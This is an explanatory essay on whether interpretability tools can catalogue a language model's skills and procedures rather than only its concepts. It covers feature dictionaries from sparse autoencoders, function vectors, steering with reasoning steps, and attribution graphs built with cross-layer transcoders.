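# Whether feature dictionaries can catalogue a language model's skills and procedures, not only its concepts

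## What are feature dictionaries, and what would a catalogue of skills have to do?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers choose the training data and the training method, but nobody writes down what the finished network can do or how it does it. Its knowledge is stored in billions of unlabelled numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the computation from those numbers. One of its main tools is the feature dictionary, a long list of patterns in a model's internal activity. Many of these patterns match something a person can name, such as a city, a programming language or a flattering tone. The dictionaries therefore list a good deal of what a model can represent, but researchers disagree about whether they, or the methods built on them, could also list what a model can *do*.

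Developers would like such a list because they tend to discover some of a model's skills late. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) noted that creators and users routinely discover previously unknown capabilities in a large model, some of them harmful, even years after its training. A case from spring 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's staff found in internal testing that the model could turn software vulnerabilities into partial exploits and combine these into complete attacks. They call this a step-change over earlier models, and it was one of Anthropic's main reasons for holding back a general release. Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks; the skill came from training in coding,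 reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The research institute Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to check whether the claims were exaggerated, and also found a major advance in exploit development.

Ordinary testing did catch this hacking ability, though, because the testers were looking for it. It is harder to catch an ability that nobody thinks to test for, and a list drawn from the model's internals rather than the testers' imagination would help with that.

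### Inside a transformer

Today's chatbots run on an architecture called the transformer, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at each token position is called the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. The model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

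Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes information from the residual stream at some tokens and adds it to the residual stream at another. This is how the vector for "she" can carry information about the person named two sentences earlier.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and maps the result back to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the layer's neurons. In the simplest version, the function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

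### Why researchers look past single neurons

Listing what activates each neuron mostly doesn't work as a catalogue, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

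The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in very small networks. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. For example, a plane has two dimensions, but it has room for three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, measuring the activity along each direction gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two. A ReLU then sets the negative values to zero, so the readout is exactly right. If two features are active with strength 1, the readout gives only 0.5 for each of them.

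A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions with little interference, as long as the features seldom occur together. Most rarely do. For example, few passages are both Korean text and an HTTP request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only a few features are active on any given input, so most of the possible collisions never happen at the same time. A space with thousands of dimensions can also hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

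Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways too. Still, most researchers give superposition as their reason for looking for features as directions that cut across many neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the features are hidden directions, somebody has to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished language model. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for each feature:

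f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and f is a list of m numbers, one per feature, with m usually much larger than the length of x. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of feature directions d₁ to dₘ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of activations:

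loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, training would be pointless because, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains, the encoder has more outputs than inputs and could memorise x. The penalty favours solutions that describe each activation with a handful of features and leave the rest at zero.

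Researchers want to penalise the number of active features, but a count gives gradient descent, the training algorithm, no slope to follow, so they penalise the sum of the features' strengths instead. The network could then halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. To prevent this, researchers typically fix the length of each direction at one. Newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features at each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

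A feature dictionary is the full set of learned features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Most of their close analysis concerns a dictionary with 4,096 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2026, a new edition of work from 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

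For a catalogue of skills, one detail of the loss matters more than the rest. Nothing in it refers to the language model's output. An SAE learns to describe what is present at one place in the network, and what later layers do with it plays no part in the training. (A transcoder, a close relative, learns to reproduce what an MLP layer computes from its input, which brings it nearer to the model's operations.)

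### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without labels. To label one, a researcher or an automated pipeline collects the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. They can also test the label by strengthening or suppressing the feature in the running model and checking whether the output changes as expected.

Labels of this kind need some caution, because they can describe a feature's strongest activations but fit the weaker ones poorly. The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is named after the Golden Gate Bridge because the texts that activate it most strongly are about the bridge. However, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

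Many entries don't stand for anything as meaningful as a bridge. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 entries at random from a standard dictionary of 65,536 for the model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. An entry passed if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a stable meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could account for. Only 17.2% passed. When they trained a dictionary on averages over longer stretches of text instead of on single tokens, the share rose to 34.8%. About two thirds of that dictionary still failed, and the test was for concepts rather than skills.

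### Concepts, skills and procedures

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. It need not have a human name. A skill is something a model can do across a range of inputs, and a procedure is the ordered steps the model takes to do it.

A language model may well have a feature that is active whenever the text concerns chess, whether that text is a list of moves, a biography of a grandmaster or a joke about castling. That feature represents a concept, and the model could have it even if it played badly or not at all. Playing well is a skill. One procedure for it would be to work out from the list of moves where every piece stands, come up with candidate moves, discard the illegal ones, and compare the rest by how the opponent could reply. No single label describes all these steps. The model might instead match the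 opening moves against games from its training data. An observer couldn't tell the two procedures apart for the first ten moves, but could once the game reached a position that no earlier game contained.

Models that reason at length before answering provide a real example of this gap. They sometimes backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another, and typically use a word like "wait" when they do. Wang and colleagues show a feature that is active on "wait" in passages with backtracking, but equally in passages with no reasoning, such as "Please wait by the entrance." A researcher who saw only the backtracking passages could easily have labelled the feature "backtracking". When Wang and colleagues removed the verbal cues from their test passages, the two token-level dictionaries they tried found less than 5% of the backtracking, while the dictionary they had trained on longer stretches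 of text found 66%. Even this result only shows that the dictionary detects backtracking in text. It doesn't explain how the model determines that an approach has failed, or what it does next.

### Four requirements

A catalogue of skills would have to cover nearly all of a model's skills. It would have to divide them consistently enough that two careful teams working on the same model would produce roughly the same entries. The entries would have to hold across prompts and predict what the model can do on untested inputs. This standard is stricter than the one researchers usually apply to dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, ask that people can interpret when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and that the features together account for a large part of what the layer does. A dictionary could meet all three conditions without listing any skills.

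Coverage is hard to measure. A common check on a dictionary, described in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. But the result is an average over ordinary text, so a skill that matters in one document out of a million hardly affects it. Writing exploits is probably such a skill. Nobody has an independent count of a model's skills either, so we can't calculate what fraction a dictionary covers. Even for concepts, Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features for Claude 3 Sonnet is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether it captures the model's computations faithfully.

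Feature dictionaries may be unstable even when they catalogue only concepts. According to Barez and colleagues, when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data and change only the random starting point, often fewer than half of the features recur, although broader clusters of related features may recur more reliably. The entries also depend on the dictionary's size. A feature for "bank" in a small dictionary can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. Skills might split the same way, so that "arithmetic" could be one entry or forty.

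Barez and colleagues' survey shows a trade-off between finding entries that hold across prompts and discovering skills that nobody suspected. Some researchers start from a capability, defined by a set of test queries, and search for the smallest circuit (a set of connected components) that reproduces the model's performance on those queries. Their result applies to many prompts, but the method is unlikely to turn up an unsuspected skill because someone has to think of the capability first. Other researchers start from a single query and trace which features influenced the answer, recording the trace in an attribution graph. They don't need to guess the skill in advance, but their result describes only that one prompt.

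The main reason to build a catalogue would be to predict a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because a model that fails a hundred tests may pass the next if it is worded differently. A good account of the model's procedure could do better. If an entry described a model that plays chess only by matching positions against old games, we could predict that it would play badly in an unfamiliar endgame without testing it, which we couldn't do from an entry that read only "chess". It is hardest to predict what a model can do by combining skills. If a catalogue of Mythos Preview had correctly listed finding a flaw and writing a partial exploit as separate skills, but had no entry for joining the parts into an attack, it would have missed what most concerned Anthropic's testers.

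## Do dictionaries already contain features that stand for skills?

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is named after the texts that activate it. Researchers can also name a feature after its effect on the model's output, usually with a verb label of the form "say X". A "say Paris" feature would be active at the end of "The capital of France is" and would make "Paris" more likely as the next token. A "say a capital" feature would do the same for capitals in general, which begins to sound like something the model does. The best case that dictionaries already list skills starts with these output features and adds directions that make a model translate, give antonyms or go back over its own reasoning.

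### Output features

To see what a feature promotes, researchers compare its direction with the model's vocabulary. At the end of the network, the model gives each token t a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final vector with a fixed output vector uₜ for that token. An active feature i adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. If we ignore a final rescaling, its direct contribution to the logit of token t is therefore:

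fᵢ(dᵢ · uₜ)

The feature promotes the tokens for which this number is highest. The calculation leaves out the feature's effects through later layers, so deleting the feature from the running model is a stronger test.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on the simplest features, those active on a single word and its variants. Deleting them significantly lowered the logits of their words in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven pairings of a model with a set of dictionaries. But the result depended on who had trained the dictionary. With one family of dictionaries, LlamaScope, the word returned to near its old rank 96–98% of the time, apparently because other features compensated.

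Some features affect the output, but each promotes only one word. A skill has to produce different outputs for different inputs, such as "cold" for "hot" and "down" for "up", and a feature can't do that just by promoting a fixed set of words.

### Function vectors and task vectors

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", a capable model continues with "small". In 2023, two groups independently found that they could capture the task in a single vector and move it to another prompt.

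Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model examples of a task followed by a dummy query, such as "plum →", and copied the vector at the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on a real query without examples, replacing the vector at the arrow with the copied one. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with examples, while the same prompts without the copied vector reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed "give the next letter" but the vector came from "change to upper case", the model gave the upper-case letter 77% of the time.

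Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They recorded the average output of every head at the last token of prompts with correct examples. Next they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed any task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. For each head they measured:

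effect = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

A few attention heads had most of the effect. For GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, the researchers took the ten strongest, added up their average outputs for a task, and called the sum the task's function vector. They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts without examples. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the larger Llama 2 (70B) rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

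Todd and colleagues computed these accuracies only on queries that the model already answered correctly when it saw ten examples, so the accuracies measure how much of an existing ability the vector can elicit, not how good that ability is.

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector is just a large output feature, such as a "say a capital" direction, by building substitute vectors that promoted the same top 100 tokens as the originals. For capitals, the substitute reached 58%, against 83% for the original, so promoting the names of capitals may account for much of the effect. The antonym vector must do something besides promoting a set of words, because its substitute reached only 5%, against 48% for the original.

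Some function vectors can even be added and subtracted. Todd and colleagues made a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" as follows:

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

Here "last-copy" is the vector for repeating the last item of a list, and the other vectors are named the same way. The same method worked better than the examples themselves for capitalising the first letter of the last word (95% against 75%), but failed for translating the last word into French (6% against 45%).

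*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) later applied the method to models that also take images, with vectors for relations between objects in a picture. But *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, it is more a summary of those examples than something stored permanently in the model. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a stricter test, in which a vector succeeds only if the model does nearly as well with it as with the examples. GPT-J's vector for turning verbs into the past tense would fail this test, since it worked on only 20% of the words that the model got right from examples.

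*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) raises a problem for dictionary entries meant to hold across prompts. It ranks attention heads by how strongly they cause the model to do a task, and separately by how consistently they represent the same concept when the format changes, for example from an open question to multiple choice. The top 20 heads in the two rankings hardly overlap, so a search for the most stable representation of a concept would mostly miss the heads that cause the model to do the task.

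Neither of the 2023 groups used a dictionary, and both chose their tasks in advance. A function vector is in the same space as a dictionary's features, so an SAE would have to reconstruct it from some of them, but it might need one feature or many. These experiments show that models contain directions that trigger skills, but not whether a dictionary gives each direction its own feature.

### Steering with reasoning steps

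Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used a dictionary to draw up a list of reasoning behaviours. They studied thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and compared each with its base model, the plain text predictor its developers built it from. An earlier study, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), had based its list, which included deduction and testing examples, on a reading of 100 chains of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues instead averaged a thinking model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained SAEs on the averages, choosing dictionaries with only 5 to 15 features. A language model then labelled each feature from sentences that activated it. The features are meant to stand for steps such as checking an intermediate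 result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.

They didn't steer with the dictionary's own directions, because the directions that best reconstruct activations need not be the ones that cause a behaviour. Instead, they trained a separate vector for each category:

1. They ran the thinking model's text through the base model and marked the positions where the two models predicted different next tokens.
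2. They used the SAE to assign each of these positions to a category.
3. They adjusted the category's vector until adding it to the base model's activations made the thinking model's token more likely. A small extra network set the strength.

Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid. The base model writes the answer. Wherever the thinking model would have continued differently, the SAE uses the thinking model's activations to pick a category, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model.

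On GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5%, its thinking version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. On the harder MATH500, the scores were 61.1%, 95.8% and 81.8%. Across four models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model's own successful attempts, the hybrids closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base and thinking versions while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. Results were much worse for distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. The paper reports an average of 11% for these, but the four distilled models in its table average 8.5%, and the figure reaches 11% only if a fifth model that had both kinds of training is included.

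Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model *when* to take steps that its base model can already take, while distillation adds new steps. They concede that the low figure for distilled models could also come from flaws in how they trained the vectors.

Choosing the categories at random cut the recovery from 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid do worse than the base model alone. These results would be unlikely if the vectors only made the text sound like reasoning. I know of no better evidence in these studies for a list of skills drawn from a dictionary. However, the list is short, leans towards mathematics, and works only with the thinking model running alongside to decide when each entry applies.

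### Reasoning or its usual wording?

A feature that is active during reasoning may respond only to words that are common in written reasoning, as the "wait" feature did. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* For each combination, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, which is how earlier studies had picked out reasoning features. They then inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature into the ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features became more active, though this count includes some small effects.

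They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, it guessed what the feature detected, then tried to write two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that left it almost inactive. After up to ten rounds, none of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down". The test is severe, and might turn up exceptions to many good concept features too. Still, the features activated on text without reasoning and stayed almost inactive on paraphrased reasoning, as we would expect if they tracked wording.

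Ma and colleagues trace the problem partly to the sparsity penalty. Suppose reasoning produces a cue in one fixed direction, which goes with words like "wait", and a varied part spread over many other directions, because the same kind of reasoning can take many forms. Even if the dictionary has a perfect direction for each component, the penalty λ shrinks every strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Let the cue and the varied part each have a length of about 1, and let λ be 0.2. The cue keeps a strength of 0.9. If the varied part is spread over 1,000 directions, its strength in each is typically about 0.03, below the cut-off of 0.1. By their formula, less than 0.2% of its squared length survives. Real SAE training is messier, but the calculation shows how a dictionary could capture the cue while missing most of the reasoning that comes with it.

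The information may still be in the model. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with labels supplied in advance. GPT-5 labelled each passage of mathematical reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deduction or arithmetic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations scored 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best classifier that saw only the words. The probe still scored 0.92 on passages containing words typical of a different operation.

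Ma and colleagues allow that reasoning may be spread across many features, since their results concern only single ones. That would also help explain why Wang and colleagues detected backtracking better with a dictionary trained on longer stretches of text. But a probe finds only operations that somebody has labelled, so it can't replace a dictionary for discovering new ones.

Suppressing a supposed reasoning feature doesn't necessarily show what it does either. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing any of three leading "thinking" features sharply reduced mathematical notation and almost eliminated boxed final answers. It attributes this to the features carrying both reasoning and formatting. An experimenter who measured only correct boxed answers could have mistaken a loss of formatting for a loss of reasoning.

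### Skills from principal components

In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) looked for skills in a model's activations but chose not to use a sparse dictionary. They wanted a short list of skills that didn't overlap, whereas an SAE splits activity into many small pieces, often at the level of single tokens, such as words beginning with "w". The maths solutions they studied were up to 8,000 tokens long, and they suspected that a few broad skills accounted for most of the differences between solutions.

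They therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method. It finds the direction along which a set of examples differs most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining difference, and so on. For each solution they joined the activations from all layers into one long vector per token and averaged these vectors over the tokens. They ran PCA on the averages. To label a component, they showed GPT-5 the solutions at its two ends and asked for a summary of the contrast, so each label is a pair. The first three for two models were:

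| Component | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic calculus derivations / conceptual discrete reasoning | Combinatorial strategy proofs / symbolic calculus computations |
| 2 | Elementary numeric computation / advanced theoretical analysis | Elementary numeric computation / abstract theorem reasoning |
| 3 | Short arithmetic answers / long rigorous proofs | Abstract proof arguments / concrete numeric, geometry |

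Human lists of mathematical skills are usually organized by subject or difficulty. The components relate more to how a solution is worked out. When Kang and colleagues labelled the solutions by subject, one component separated calculus from number theory fairly well, but the most prominent component did not separate the subjects. The same solutions also yielded different lists of components for the two models.

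Kang and colleagues used the components mainly to choose training data. They ranked 50,000 solutions along a component and trained the model on those nearest one end. They chose the component by running short pilot trainings on 1,000 examples each, and the results correlated well with those of full training (r = 0.73 over 20 directions). With 10,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B reached 60.75% on MATH-500, against 50% with randomly chosen examples. On problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, it reached 28% against 20%. The abstract's gains of "up to 20%" and "41%" appear to be relative. The best method based on a human list of skills came close, with 59% on MATH-500 and 25% on the AMC problems. Llama3-8B, trained on 1,000 examples, gained about 4 points over random selection on MATH-500.

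They also tried the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. Many jailbreaks that looked different as text produced similar activations. A model trained on 100 prompts chosen to be far apart in activation space refused 498 of about 2,000 test attacks, while one trained on 100 random prompts refused 461.

Steering had a smaller effect. Adding Llama's first component to its activations raised the share of problems the model solved in at least one of eight attempts from 71% to 75.8%. But subtracting the component also raised the share, to 74.2%. If one end of the component stood for the skill the model needed, we'd expect subtraction to lower the share. A comparison with random directions would help show how much the gain depends on this component.

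Kang and colleagues have good evidence that the components are useful for selecting data, but it is less clear that they are skills the model has. The solutions came from other, stronger models, so the components describe how Llama represents mathematics it reads. Llama had a component for symbolic calculus but scored only 23% on MATH-500. Kang and colleagues also note that the labels are sometimes coarse and that PCA may miss structure that richer methods, including SAEs, could find.

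### Detecting, triggering and carrying out a skill

These studies use words like "skill" and "reasoning feature" for directions with different roles. A direction may detect that a task is under way, trigger a skill, or carry out a step of it. If a researcher finds a feature that is active whenever a model adds two numbers, three interventions would help establish what it does.

The researcher could delete the feature while the model completes "36 + 59 =". If the model still answers 95, the feature probably detects addition but doesn't perform it, unless another feature has compensated for the deletion, as seems to have happened in LlamaScope.

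Researchers could activate the feature while the model processes a prompt that doesn't ask for a sum, such as "36, 59 →". If the model now answers 95, and answers 41 for "12, 29 →", the feature triggers addition.

Researchers could also swap the feature for a related one and see how the answer changes. If the feature triggers addition, replacing it with one that triggers multiplication should change the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 2,124, because the model now multiplies the same numbers. A feature that carries out a step of the addition holds part of the result, so replacing "the sum ends in 5" with "the sum ends in 8" should change 95 to 98. The lookup-table features that researchers have found in addition are good candidates for this second kind of feature.

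By these tests, Jeong and colleagues' probes detect operations. Function vectors trigger skills, and Venhoff and colleagues' trained vectors seem to do the same, with the dictionary used as a detector to select which trained vector to apply. None of these experiments isolates a direction that carries out a step.

A function vector can't contain the whole skill, because Hendel and colleagues computed theirs before the model saw the real query. The same antonym vector leads to "cold" after "hot" and "down" after "up", so the rest of the network must supply the specific antonyms. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains for them to trigger. They compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which can be used to call a function but doesn't contain its code. Hendel and colleagues say they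 can't explain how the model uses the vector.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) comes close to separating the trigger for a skill from the mechanism that carries it out. It describes a vector, computed from a base model's activations, that reliably caused backtracking when added to the reasoning model made from that base, but not when added to the base model itself. Because the direction was present in both models, a catalogue that inferred the skill from the direction would have wrongly listed backtracking as a skill of the base model.

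Even a trigger that works doesn't reveal the procedure the model follows. A "play chess" vector would get the same entry whether it made the model search through possible replies or match the position against old games. A trigger also doesn't show how well the model performs. Jeong and colleagues found that the pattern for an operation weakens but persists when the step contains a factual error, so even a reliable detector of deduction doesn't show that the deduction is sound.

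A model's score on a skill can also depend on how the skill is triggered. When Todd and colleagues asked GPT-J for the capital of the last country in a list, it succeeded 32% of the time with ten examples, 15% with a function vector extracted from examples, and 60% with the vector they had made by addition and subtraction. A dictionary entry based on the examples alone would have understated the model's ability by about half.

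## What does an attribution graph explain about one prompt, and what does it miss?

Adding the antonym vector to a model makes it answer "cold" to "hot", but doesn't show how the model gets from one word to the other. To see that, researchers have to trace the computation from prompt to answer and identify the intermediate results. One tool for this is the attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to other features and to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The graphs have revealed some real intermediate steps, but they leave out much of the computation, and the sparse network used to build them may follow a different procedure from the model it imitates.

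### Replacing the MLP layers

It is hard to trace SAE features from one layer to the next because the nonlinear neurons of an MLP layer stand between them, so one feature's effect on another depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP layer itself. It takes the layer's input h, computes a sparse list of feature strengths z, and uses them to predict the layer's output y:

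z = f(Eh + b)

ŷ = Dz + b′

Here E, D, b and b′ are learned, and the function f sets most of the strengths to zero. Each feature has an input direction (a row of E), which determines what activates it, and an output direction (a column of D), which it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can find one feature's direct influence on a later one by taking the dot product of the first feature's output direction with the second's input direction, without going through the neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* adopted the method to look for circuits that hold for any input.

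With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graphs become repetitive, because a model often strengthens the same feature over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the feature strengths there are:

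aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT then predicts the layer's MLP output from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

The matrix D₁ₗ holds the output directions from layer 1's features to layer l, and so on. Training minimises the following loss, where the first sum runs over the layers and the second over all the features:

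loss = Σₗ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

The vector dᵢ is all of feature i's output directions joined end to end, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about λ to the penalty, however strong it is. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the penalty in a basic SAE, which sums their strengths. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

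Swapping every MLP layer for the CLT's prediction, while leaving the attention layers in place, gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the largest CLT produced the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate this figure. On the other half of these prompts, the features alone lead to a different answer. Small errors at one layer change the input to the next, and the CLT was trained only on activations from the original model.

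### Building the graph

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model until it matches the original exactly:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which specify how much each head takes from each token. They also record the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors before each layer. They hold all of these fixed.
2. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction.

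The result is the *local replacement model*. It reproduces every activation and the output on this prompt, but it would do so even if the features were nonsense, because the error terms correct whatever the features get wrong.

With attention and rescaling fixed, features influence each other linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation times a weight:

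A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

The weight sums the contributions of every path from the source's output directions to the target's input direction, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. The direct part, called the virtual weight, is the same for every prompt, while the part through the heads depends on where they attend.

The edges into a feature add up to the number that JumpReLU compares with the feature's threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2. It receives 1.5 from a "Texas" feature (strength 5, weight 0.3) and 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature (strength 3, weight 0.4). The total is 2.7, so the feature is active. Without the Texas feature, it would receive only 1.2 and stay at zero. Researchers can test this kind of prediction by suppressing a feature.

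Besides the features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute size of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, A² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is therefore:

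B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the two thresholds by hand so that a person could read the graphs.

A person then labels the features and groups related ones into supernodes. For example, when the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

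### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used an attribution graph to find out which it did.

In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features. Both groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". Some "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, without going through the "Texas" features. So the model seems to combine a two-step procedure with a memorised association.

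All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in Haiku itself. They finalized their labels and groups first, then suppressed one group at a time. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

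They also tried replacing the intermediate result. They identified a group of "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the later layers must have looked up the capital of whichever state the features represented. The "Texas" features therefore hold a partial result that the rest of the computation uses, which the experiments with function vectors lacked. Swapping in other places also worked, although those that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

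The change in the answer is better evidence than the changes in the other features. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will output "Sacramento".

The catalogue entry "finds the capital of the state containing a city" now has a procedure attached, at least for Dallas. The graph doesn't show how often Haiku uses the same steps for other cities, or whether the shortcut alone is enough for famous ones.

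### How much a graph accounts for

Ameisen and colleagues measure a graph's coverage with two scores. The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. The *completeness score* is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, averaged over all nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output.

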